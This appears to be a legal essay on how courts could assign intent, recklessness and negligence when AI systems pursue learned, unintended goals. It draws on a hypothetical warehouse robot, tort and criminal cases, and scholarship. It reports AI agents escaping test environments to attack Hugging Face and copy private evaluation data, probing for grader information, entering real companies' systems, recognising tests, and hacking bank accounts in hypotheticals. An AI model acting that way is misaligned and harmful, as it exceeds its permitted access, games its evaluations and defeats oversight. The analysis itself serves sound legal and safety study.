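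This reading is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's latest publicly available model when it disclosed the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). Testing a model already on sale is not pre-release testing. Agents running on Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. But they were a small minority, so the Commission would have to base its case on their part of the attack or persuade a court that Article 55 covers the rest. For Anthropic, the answer may differ between runs, depending on whether the model was already on the market.

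The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exclusion may not apply to the two companies, even though their models reached the real world. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system *for its intended purpose* outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company intended its models to leave one. A company might therefore lose the exemption if it deliberately tested its agents on the open internet, but keep it if they got there by accident.

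## Whose intent counts when the aim was learned?

Regulators can act on a model's tendencies without asking what anyone intended, but courts often have to ask, because many crimes and some civil wrongs depend on a person's state of mind. The warehouse robot steers around the racks to reach the loading door, much as a person who wanted to get there would, even though no person wanted it to go there.

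### Which wrongs require which state of mind

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code ranks purpose as the most culpable mental state, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. When an AI system has learned its aim, the boundary between recklessness and negligence matters most, because a prosecutor must prove what somebody was actually aware of to establish recklessness or anything above it.

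Tort law defines intent a little differently. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats people as intending a result if they desire it or know it is substantially certain to follow. Most of the examples below come from Ayres and Balkin and from Gervais and Nay.

| Wrong or rule | State of mind required |
|---|---|
| Battery and other intentional torts | Desire for the result, or knowledge that it is substantially certain |
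| Defaming a public figure | Knowledge that the statement is false, or reckless disregard of its falsity |
| Making criminal threats online | Some awareness that the words are threatening |
| Reckless endangerment | Recklessness, even if nobody comes to harm |
| Negligence | None, since careless conduct is enough |
| Copyright infringement | None for liability, but wilful infringers can owe up to $150,000 per work |
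| Making a contract | None, since the test is how a reasonable person would read the conduct |

Computer-crime statutes, including California's, often require that a person act knowingly.

Learned aims cause fewer legal problems where the law does not consider states of mind. In 1954 a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller insisted he had signed as a joke. US statutes on electronic commerce now recognise contracts that software makes without human review.

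### Where the gap lies

Gervais and Nay imagine a trading system that develops a strategy of market manipulation by itself. Criminal courts treat repeated conduct that adapts to obstacles as evidence of purpose, so a jury could infer purpose if a human trader did the same. In their example, though, the system persisted, and no programmer, deployer or user had that purpose. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap".

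To test whether AI agents behave this way, Gervais and Nay told an agent to build a web server with a login system, then sabotaged its work with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In 50 trials the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective. This is reasonable evidence that agents show the persistence from which courts infer purpose in people. But the experimenters chose the objective, so the trials aren't evidence of an aim nobody chose. The CoinRun agent, which ran skilfully past the coin, is a better example.

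*Operational Agency* describes a similar gap in copyright law. A user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system launches agents that copy vast amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, because the law treats them as property. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and didn't know about the copying. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses.

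The gap is narrower than these examples suggest, because an injured worker can sue for negligence without proving what anyone intended. It remains a problem for wrongs that require at least recklessness, including many that carry prison sentences or punitive damages.

### Does a chain of human intentions close the gap?

One answer is that human intention was there all along. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, an article in the journal PNAS, argues that no machine-learning system can start to learn until a person has specified its objective function. (Hilbert discloses having testified as an expert in ongoing litigation over social media algorithms and AI.) From that function, a chain of deliberate choices runs through five layers:

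| Layer | Who decides | What they decide | For the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors and the AI developer | What to optimise | A reward for each parcel at the blue bay |
| 1. Training and alignment | The AI developer | Data, architecture and refinement | Training in a single building |
| 2. Deployment | The provider or deployer | Setting, users and safeguards | Installation in a building with another layout |
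| 3. Use | The user | The particular instruction | An order to deliver a parcel |
| 4. Duty of care | Users and operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Checking where the parcels end up |

On this view, the output of an AI system combines many people's intentions. A court should trace the choices at each layer, ask how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was, and divide the liability accordingly.

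Hilbert explains the grading with dice. A manufacturer who makes a one-sided die knows which face will land up, and so intends that result, while one who makes a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. The second manufacturer never intended that sequence but could have calculated its probability, so any blame would be for recklessness or negligence, and a clear warning might shift responsibility to the user. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is roughly right for one particular number. For any number it is about 0.08%.) In this analogy, a language model is a die with an astronomical number of sides, and its developer shaped the odds.

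The analogy fits a chatbot that occasionally produces something terrible, but it is less suited to the robot, which goes to the door every time the bay is elsewhere. A closer comparison would be a die that rolls fairly on its maker's table but always shows a six on anyone else's.

Hilbert traces behaviours such as goal misgeneralization and reward hacking to human intentions interacting with a training environment, writing that they "do not originate from nowhere". The chain from human intent to the system's behaviour would break only if a system could rewrite its own objective function and replace every goal that derived from a human, which Hilbert says no existing system can do. Using another model to generate the reward lengthens the chain but doesn't break it.

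But a developer's intention can lead to a robot's aim without determining what that aim is. The developer intended parcels to reach the blue bay and rewarded exactly that, but in the training building a robot that sought the door would have earned the same reward as one that sought the bay. The developer's intention did not determine which of the two emerged. The robot also departed from its specified objective while the reward function stayed exactly as the developer had written it.

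Hilbert also relies on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends. This is persuasive when a person picks the means. But driving to the door was not a means of reaching the bay, and nobody at the company picked it. Anscombe's point comes closer to fitting instrumental subgoals, though the system still selects the means there. Hilbert's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which the article describes as the fastest path the model found to a good score on a security benchmark. METR's findings fit that description poorly, since the agents could already generate the flags and were mainly looking for information about the grader.

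Most of Hilbert's conclusion about liability still holds, because it requires only that deliberate decisions made this *category* of output a foreseeable and characteristic risk of the enterprise, not that anyone intended the harmful output. For the robot, the relevant decision is the developer's choice, at layer 1, to train in one building. A court could find that choice careless without finding that the developer intended anything about doors. The argument fails only where a wrong requires purpose or knowledge about the result. For example, a prosecutor can't prove that a developer meant to injure a worker just by proving that the developer designed the reward deliberately.

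### Can objective standards replace intent?

Ayres and Balkin accept that AI systems lack intentions and propose two legal substitutes for intent. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, courts could instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. Both proposals rest on the principle that using software instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care.

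The law requires a guilty state of mind partly to protect human freedom. A newspaper that could lose a lawsuit over every honest mistake about a politician might stop writing about politicians. Fear of lawsuits does not deter an AI program, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. If a chatbot invented crimes and attributed them to a real person, they would treat it like a defectively designed product and ask whether its developer took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs and testing. Whether the chatbot acted with malice would be irrelevant. A person who writes a prompt to extract defamatory claims about a public figure, and then publishes them, would still count as malicious.

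In December 2023, US Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have removed the state-of-mind requirement for certain securities violations involving AI. Anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations would have had a defence.

This approach works well for learned aims because a court can ask whether a careful developer would have tested the robot in a second building, without having to determine what aim the robot had learned. The answer depends largely on how foreseeable the problem was.

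Ayres and Balkin's approach could also discourage lawful work, because liability would fall on people, who can be deterred even if software can't. A volunteer who hosts a free model might withdraw it for fear of a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin answer a related objection, that the public has a right to receive what AI systems produce, but they say little about developers who give up lawful projects. Their presumption of intent also goes further than the authority they cite, the Restatement's comment, which treats people as intending a result when they *know* it is substantially certain. Presuming intent from foreseeability alone could turn ordinary carelessness into an intentional tort, which typically brings broader liability and fewer defences.

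The proposal is hardest to apply in criminal law. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court held that theft of government property requires criminal intent. A court that replaced "knowingly" with "unreasonably" in a criminal statute would be rewriting it, which is the legislature's job. The proposal is far less radical in civil cases, where judges would mostly be applying existing negligence and product liability rules.

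### What did the programmer know?

Courts have already had to decide whose state of mind counts when a program acts alone. In April 2017, a failure in the systems of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left few offers on its market. Quoine's platform automatically closed some customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price it could find. That price, about 10 bitcoin each, was far above the market price and came from software run by the trading firm B2C2. Quoine reversed the trades. It argued that its customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known or should have known this.

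No human on either side knew about the trades when they happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) therefore examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen. It asked whether, when he wrote the software, he knew or a reasonable person in his position would have known that only somebody making a mistake would accept the extreme prices it offered, and whether he was trying to profit from that mistake. The court found that he had set those prices mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To foresee these trades, he would have had to predict a "perfect storm" of events. A majority of four judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

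The court limited its reasoning to what it called deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input and generally do only what a programmer has programmed them to do. A judge can trace the output of such software back to a person's decision. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when the software is not deterministic. The law firm Kingsley Napley notes that the case might have been much harder if the programmer had not fixed the price limits in advance, and that the relevant person is hard to identify when a whole team writes the code.

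Determinism may be the wrong place to draw the line, though, because the robot, with its fixed parameters, may well be deterministic too. But no programmer specified its trip to the door. A judge who traced the trip back would find millions of numbers that an optimisation algorithm had set, and no programmer could explain why the robot went there.

Two parts of the judgment would still be useful in the robot case. The programmer need not have foreseen the exact mistake, only a mistake of that type. The relevant period also runs from the programming until the contract is made, so a firm that discovers a problem later and keeps its software running to exploit it cannot rely on its earlier ignorance. By analogy, a court would look at everything the robot's developer learned from tests and customers before the accident. This is only an analogy, because the judgment concerned mistakes in contracts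 under Singapore law, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

### Can a court read intent from behaviour?

Another option is to examine the system itself. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a formal definition of intention. Let a be the action an agent took and a′ another action it could have taken. The agent intended to cause an outcome o if, for some a′,

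value of a ≤ value of a′ when o is guaranteed to happen anyway.

In other words, if the agent could have had outcome o without doing a, it would have had no reason to prefer a. The full definition compares whole policies, allows for several reasons at once, and excludes outcomes that contribute nothing to the choice. In one of their examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not have started the fire if the money had been coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if something else had been about to destroy it.

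Suppose the robot acts as if it earned one point for each parcel at the loading door, and its alternative is to stay where it is.

| What is guaranteed to happen anyway | Value of driving to the door | Value of staying put | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | (baseline) |
| The parcel arrives at the door | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The worker suffers the injury | 1 | 0 | No |

The robot intended to bring the parcel to the door, and the injury was a side effect. So even if the law treated the robot as a person, this test would not show that it meant to hurt anyone. Ward and colleagues define only what lawyers call direct intent, which roughly corresponds to purpose. Battery law also counts results as intended if a person knows they are substantially certain. To apply that standard to the robot, an expert would need evidence of what it predicted about the worker.

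An outside observer cannot see the values in the table, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of the test, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the original CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin did not by itself explain why it ran. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course, so it had intended to get the coin. An engineer could test the robot similarly with a conveyor that carries every parcel to the loading door. If the robot stopped making the trip, it had probably been trying to get parcels there.

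If the robot kept driving, it would be hard to tell whether it had some other aim or had never encountered a conveyor and did not know how to respond to one. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches their definition for agents that respond optimally to every change in their surroundings, but real systems only approximate such agents.

The test can also indicate intent where there may be none. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under a literal reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or given more weight to the model's training to avoid harm. Ward and colleagues describe both possibilities without choosing between them. The test also requires a working copy of the system,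 which METR's investigators did not have for the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

*Operational Agency* proposes using a system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. The system's goal-directedness serves as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A court would place these on a causal graph connecting developers, deployers and users, and use the graph to divide responsibility among them. The safety features are the most useful of the three, since people chose them and a court can compare them with what other companies do. Goal-directedness is a poor proxy when the goal was learned, and it becomes more misleading as a system gets better at pursuing a misgeneralized goal. The proposal assumes that training rewards reflect human decision-making, but the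 robot's movement towards the door is no evidence of what its developer wanted.

Gervais and Nay would weigh five factors before treating AI conduct as intentional: the system's autonomy, its persistence, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it operates. The last two are reasons to hold someone responsible for the result rather than signs of intention, and Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their factors justify attributing conduct to people and do not detect a mental state. They would treat a system as acting intentionally in tort but not in criminal law, and they reject criminal guilt for machines because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish one.

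Some recent statutes describe AI conduct by comparison with human crimes. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, doubt that concepts like mens rea suit AI systems. They also note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if committed by a human". This wording avoids the question of whether a model can commit a crime, but it does not entirely avoid intent. Taking something by mistake is not theft, so an official applying the phrase must still decide what state of mind to assume that human has. A behavioural test of intention might be most useful under these statutes, where the consequence is a duty to manage or report a risk rather than a conviction.

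### Can a company know what its system represents?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that they were out of bounds, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real. If employees had written those things, a court might well have attributed their knowledge to their employer. It is much less clear that a court can do the same with a model.

Companies have no minds, so courts treat a company as knowing what the people in it know. The Supreme Court accepted in 1909 that a corporation can be criminally liable through its agents. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed the knowledge of several employees to be combined. Gervais and Nay call such attribution an explicit legal fiction, justified by the need to hold powerful organisations accountable. A court could extend the fiction to AI agents for the same reason. Ayres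 and Balkin's principle also supports this extension, since a company should not avoid being treated as knowing something by replacing an employee with a program.

For now, the case against treating everything a model encodes as its company's knowledge is stronger. Sen Sharma and colleagues showed that researchers can sometimes find the next step of a task encoded inside a model, but this takes deliberate research that most developers will not have done for any given behaviour. If the law treated a company as knowing everything its models encoded, the company would be held to know countless things that no employee had considered, and knowledge would no longer identify people who deserve more blame. A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it can leave out what caused the behaviour.

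The most workable rule is probably to treat a company as knowing what its people have learned, including from the model's records. Under that rule, Anthropic learned that its models had entered real companies' systems when it reviewed its test runs in July, although the first incident was in April. Its failure to look sooner would bear on whether it took enough care. Alerts from automatic monitoring are a harder case, since a company that installs a monitor and then ignores its alerts resembles one that leaves its mail unopened.

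A company that deliberately avoids learning a fact can still be treated as knowing it. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not. The Singapore court likewise treated shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. Gervais and Nay argue that a developer who declines to stress-test an opaque system may be wilfully blind in this sense. That seems too broad, because a developer who never suspected a problem was not aware of a high probability of one. The doctrine fits a developer who sees the robot miss a relocated bay and cancels the follow-up test to avoid learning more.

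### When does ignoring a warning become reckless?

Gervais and Nay regard recklessness as one of the most promising criminal-law routes, because it depends on a person's decision to deploy the system. Nobody has to have wanted the harm or foreseen exactly how it would happen. The Model Penal Code even makes it an offence to put someone recklessly in danger when no injury follows. For the robot's developer, the answer would depend on what its staff had seen and how they had understood it:

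| What the developer had seen before the accident | Probable state of mind |
|---|---|
| Only published research on systems that learn wrong goals | Negligence at most |
| One failed test, which staff sincerely blamed on a faulty camera | Negligence at most |
| Repeated trips to the door in tests, after which a manager approved the sale anyway | Recklessness |
| Injuries at several customers' warehouses, with the robots still running | Recklessness, possibly knowledge |

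Knowledge would be hard to prove even in the last case. The prosecutor would have to show that the developer was practically certain somebody would be hurt, not just that the robots would go to the door.

Gervais and Nay expect published evidence about AI agents to move more cases from negligence into recklessness, since developers will find it harder to say they were unaware. This is plausible for well-documented behaviour, such as cheating on coding tests, but less convincing for an unusual learned goal. A developer may know that trained systems sometimes go wrong without being aware of a substantial risk that this robot will drive at people. The risk must also be unjustifiable, and a developer that had been warned would struggle to justify it, because testing the robot in a second building takes little effort.

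OpenAI's experience shows how hard it can be to prove awareness inside a large organisation. Different staff dealt with the warnings of May and June, and by OpenAI's account the people in charge of incident response still did not understand in early July what the message board was. If so, they misread the warning, which may have been careless but was not a conscious decision to run the risk. Combining what the various teams knew might let a prosecutor show that the company as a whole had the relevant facts, but recklessness also requires disregarding the risk, which is hard to do if nobody has put those facts together. A developer that ran the same test in the same way today would find it much harder to claim it was unaware.

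The focus on awareness also gives developers a reason to test less. A developer that tests its robot in ten buildings produces records that could later prove recklessness, while one that tests in a single building may truthfully deny knowing of the risk. Wilful blindness applies only to developers who already suspect a problem. Negligence deals with this better, because a court can treat the failure to test as the fault.

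## Is harm from an unintended goal foreseeable enough for negligence?

The injured worker can prove negligence by showing that a careful developer would have anticipated the danger and acted on it, even if nobody at the robot's developer knew of it. Foreseeability can affect duty, breach and the scope of liability (which lawyers also call proximate cause), so the developer can argue at several points that nobody could have foreseen the trip to the loading door. In most US states, workers' compensation replaces a negligence suit against the employer, which leaves the developer as the natural defendant.

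### The argument that nobody could have foreseen it

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave Legal Newsline an example of the problem. A self-driving hybrid car teaches itself the most efficient way to operate and learns to start every day with a full battery. One night its owners forget to plug it in, so the car runs its petrol engine in the garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the family. "Something goes wrong, but there's no perpetrator," Calo said of such cases, because nobody intended the behaviour.

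Sceptics conclude that negligence law will leave many victims without compensation. *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (Karnow, 2013) treats foreseeability as central to tort liability, and suggests that negligence and strict liability are both probably insufficient to make companies pay for harm done by autonomous robots. Karnow had raised a related problem about causation in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). More recently, *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* made a similar point about machines with emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear without anyone designing them.

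Sceptics have a serious argument that such harm is not foreseeable enough. Developers often use machine learning because they cannot work out a good solution themselves and want the system to find one they had not thought of. A harmful solution may be just as hard to predict. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, rejects the sceptics' conclusion but accepts that a system's autonomy and ability to learn could become a shield against liability if courts apply current tests narrowly.

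### Which description of the harm counts?

Courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not its exact course. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, which set off an explosion that nobody could have expected, and he suffered severe burns. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

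In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), by contrast, a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and destroyed a wharf. The Privy Council refused compensation because the defendant could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. American courts often reach similar results by asking whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the successor to the summary of American law that Ayres and Balkin quote, uses this test.

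On this approach, the family in Calo's hypothetical has a good case, since fumes from an engine in a closed garage are a well-known danger of cars. Similarly, anyone who makes heavy mobile robots can foresee that one might hit somebody. Maarten Herbosch and Gabriel Weil, legal scholars whose work Abungu summarises, favour general descriptions of this sort.

But the choice of description can decide the case. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasise the particular chain of events. For the robot, there are at least four possibilities:

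| Description of the danger | Could a careful developer foresee it? | Precaution it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| This robot will drive to this loading door | Only by testing it in another building | Correcting this robot |
| The robot may follow something that was always beside the bay in training | Yes, if the developer considers that it trained in one building | Moving the bay |
| A trained robot may pursue a proxy | Yes, at least since the CoinRun results | Varied training and testing |
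| A heavy moving machine may hit somebody | Yes | A scanner that stops the robot near people |

The right level of detail probably depends on which precaution the worker accuses the developer of omitting. If the robot had no scanner, it is enough that collisions in general were foreseeable, and the robot's learned goal hardly matters. If the complaint is that the developer trained the robot in only one building, the worker needs one of the descriptions that mention proxies, because the danger of collisions is no reason to move a blue bay around during training. The first description is too narrow, since almost no accident would be foreseeable in that much detail. A description such as "AI may do something harmful" would be too broad, because it would make every accident foreseeable.

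Courts sometimes describe the harm narrowly rather than generally. In *Doughty v. Turner* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid at an English factory, and the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because splashing was foreseeable but an eruption was not, a distinction that is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) calls foreseeability "nebulous and pliable" and notes that courts sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair. The sceptics are therefore probably wrong about what the law requires, though some judges may apply it as they expect.

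### Duty

A judge decides whether the developer owed a duty of care, and if the judge finds none, the case never reaches a jury. The worker should usually succeed on this question because, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property.

Some states also consider at this stage whether the harm was foreseeable, and Abungu sees this as the most urgent point for reform. Abungu proposes that judges in those states treat whole categories of harm as foreseeable, including physical injury from an autonomous agent's "misalignment, malfunction, or misuse", and leave the details of the case to later stages. Abungu argues that unpredictability results from "abstraction choices", in which developers favour performance over systems that people can understand and control. This is persuasive for the warehouse robot,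 whose developer could have programmed a fixed route, but less so for a chatbot, because nobody knows how to write a good one by hand. The chatbot's developer did still choose to release it.

Victims who suffer neither physical injury nor property damage face a harder problem because, as Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence law covers purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In one example, which resembles the break-ins of summer 2026, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but the company spends heavily on investigating and protecting itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently offers no redress for this, and proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them.

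### What should the developer have known?

Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have known and done, so a developer cannot excuse itself by saying nobody on its staff reads research papers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a product liability case about asbestos, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. It expected them to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products.

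By that standard, published alignment research puts the robot's developer on notice that training in a single layout can teach a wrong goal, though not which wrong goal. A defendant could also reasonably object that researchers have described many possible failures, most of which may never affect its product, and that a platform game is very different from a warehouse. This objection is weaker when the product shares the feature that caused the failure in the research, as it does here, since the blue bay was always beside the door just as the coin was always at the end of the level.

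Public warnings can also put developers on notice of a risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a user who asks a model to make money, and the model then hacks into bank accounts. They consider the hacking at least arguably foreseeable to the developer, even though neither the user nor the developer predicted it. They also think experts' warnings and companies' own acknowledgements will help plaintiffs prove that misuse is foreseeable. Ramakrishnan reasons similarly about fraud, since researchers have already observed deceptive behaviour in tests of leading models.

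A developer's own test reports are stronger evidence because they concern the system that caused the harm. OpenAI's staff saw an agent leaving notes and reaching the internet in May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. California alleges that the attack was foreseeable. What the staff saw gave OpenAI little reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but much more reason to expect that agents looking for security flaws might get out again and enter somebody's systems.

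### What is one precaution worth?

*United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard to look after it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the probability, the relevant P is the size of the reduction.

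Suppose that the robot's developer will supply 100 warehouses, and that in 20 of them the blue bay is away from the loading door. If the robot has learned to seek the door, it has a 5% chance in each of those 20 buildings of seriously injuring somebody before anyone stops it. That makes one expected injury, at a cost of $2 million. Let w be the probability that training in a single building teaches the robot to seek the door. Moving the bay around during training costs $90,000 and reduces w by 90%. Omitting this precaution is careless if

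$90,000 < 0.9 × w × $2,000,000,

which is true when w is above 5%. All these figures are invented, but w is the one that a real developer would find hardest to estimate.

| What the developer believes about w | Expected saving | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18,000 | No |
| 5% | $90,000 | Break-even |
| 10% | $180,000 | Yes |
| Probably 1%, but with a 20% chance that it is 30% | $122,400 | Yes |

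In the last row, the developer's best guess is 1%, which alone would not justify the expense. But the average across both possibilities is 6.8%, so the precaution is worthwhile. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore not a defence in itself, and it can even strengthen the case for taking care. But it makes negligence hard to prove, because one expert could sensibly say 1% and another 10%, and a jury would have little data to help it choose between them.

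The result also depends on how well the precaution works. If moving the bay reduces w by only 10%, the break-even point rises from 5% to 45%. The precaution could work that poorly, since a little variation was not enough in the cheese maze.

Testing is much easier to justify. Suppose that a trial in a second building costs $5,000 and always reveals the wrong goal, after which the developer pays $90,000 to retrain the robot. The trial is then worthwhile if

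$5,000 + w × $90,000 < 0.9 × w × $2,000,000,

which is true when w is above about 0.3%. The worker would therefore do better to complain about the missing test than about the training.

Ramakrishnan considers a much larger risk, a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. A developer can spend $10 million to reduce its probability from 2% to 1%, $50 million to reduce it to 0.5%, or $200 million to reduce it to 0.1%. By Hand's formula, even the most expensive option is worthwhile, because the last $150 million reduces the expected loss by $800 million. But the developer in the example has only $5 billion to lose. If it had to pay regardless of how careful it was, spending that $150 million would reduce its own expected losses by only $20 million. Under negligence, spending the money might let it avoid liability altogether, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main arguments for a rule based on fault.

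Juries seldom do this arithmetic. California's standard instructions, which Ramakrishnan quotes, simply tell them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

### What if nobody knows how to fix a model's goals?

The robot's developer could have moved the bay, but no developer can reliably give a general-purpose model exactly the goals they intend. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence claims fail for behaviour that developers cannot predict or prevent with current science, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

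Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that told a jury it had been unable to reduce the danger but had released the model anyway would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI has in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

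This answers Weil's point about legal doctrine, but such a case could still be hard to win. If the only adequate precaution is not to release a model, the burden of precaution (B) includes everything its users would lose, which may be a great deal if there are hundreds of millions of them. Courts can also rule that a company has no duty to refrain from making a product. Plaintiffs would usually have a stronger case if they pointed to safeguards that limit the damage whatever the model's goals are, such as isolation, monitoring and restricted access. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach suggests that such safeguards can matter.

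Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. It also covers models that a company never sells, and it lets courts consider a model's public benefits. But proving a breach can be expensive, and experts may be hard to find because many of them used to work for the leading developers or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from a "behavioral malfunction", which might be an act that would be a crime if a person committed it, a clear violation of what people expect of a safe system, or conduct contrary to the developer's specific intentions.

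The robot's trip to the door would qualify, since the developer specifically intended the robot to go to the bay. The jury would not have to find for the worker, and the developer could still show that it had taken care. The inference is strongest where a known precaution would probably have revealed the problem, and weaker where no existing test could have detected the learned goal, because even a careful developer might then have released the same model.

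### Would a test have prevented the injury?

The worker must also prove that the breach caused the accident. If the developer's fault was failing to test the robot in a second building, the worker must show that the test would probably have prevented the accident. This is unusually easy to show here because the robot's parameters are fixed. An expert can run the missing test after the accident, and if the robot drives to the door again, it would almost certainly have done the same in a test before the sale.

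Proving that a skipped test would have prevented the harm is much harder when the model may recognise tests. If it recognises 80% of tests of a particular kind and behaves well in those, one more test of that kind would have had at most a 20% chance of revealing the unintended goal. The plaintiff could then prove that the developer was careless to skip the test and still lose, because the ordinary standard of proof requires a more than 50% chance that the test would have prevented the harm.

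Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this standard when it would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman became fatally ill after a naval hospital prescribed too high a dose of a drug. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a judge or jury may infer that the act caused it. This inference would help the worker, because training in a single building makes wrong goals more likely. It would help less if experts disagreed about whether the missing precaution reduces the danger.

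### The foreseeability paradox

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the people who could foresee harmful AI behaviour have the least incentive to look for it. Ordinary users cannot be expected to spot the problem. In one of Rane's examples, a system seemed to recognise wolves well but had learned to recognise snow, which appeared in most of its pictures of wolves. Discovering this took a technical investigation, which a developer has the means to conduct but a user does not.

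Ramakrishnan finds that negligence law does not fully remove a company's incentive to avoid testing. Testing helps a company show that it was careful, but the results also give plaintiffs evidence about causation. Failing to test can itself count as fault, but that helps only a plaintiff who can show what the test would have found.

Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could well harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of its system's behaviour, providing data and code that others can check, and having independent testers try the system on a representative sample of real uses. Independent testing suits the robot case well, because a representative sample of warehouses would have included some where the bay was away from the door.

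The presumption against risky uses seems too broad, though, because it would apply even to a driverless car that crashed less often than human drivers. Rane also overstates developers' secrecy by saying that the main ones publish no behavioural testing. OpenAI, for example, publishes safety evaluations of its models. Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule can solve the incentive problem, and wants regulators or neutral experts to make sure developers look for dangers before anyone gets hurt.

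### How might jurors assign the blame?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US. The first experiment had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. Participants read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame, and how well it could have foreseen the loss.

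| What the user and the AI did | User's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 |
| User asked for money; AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

Participants clearly distinguished misuse from misalignment. But once the AI had chosen the harmful method, whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference.

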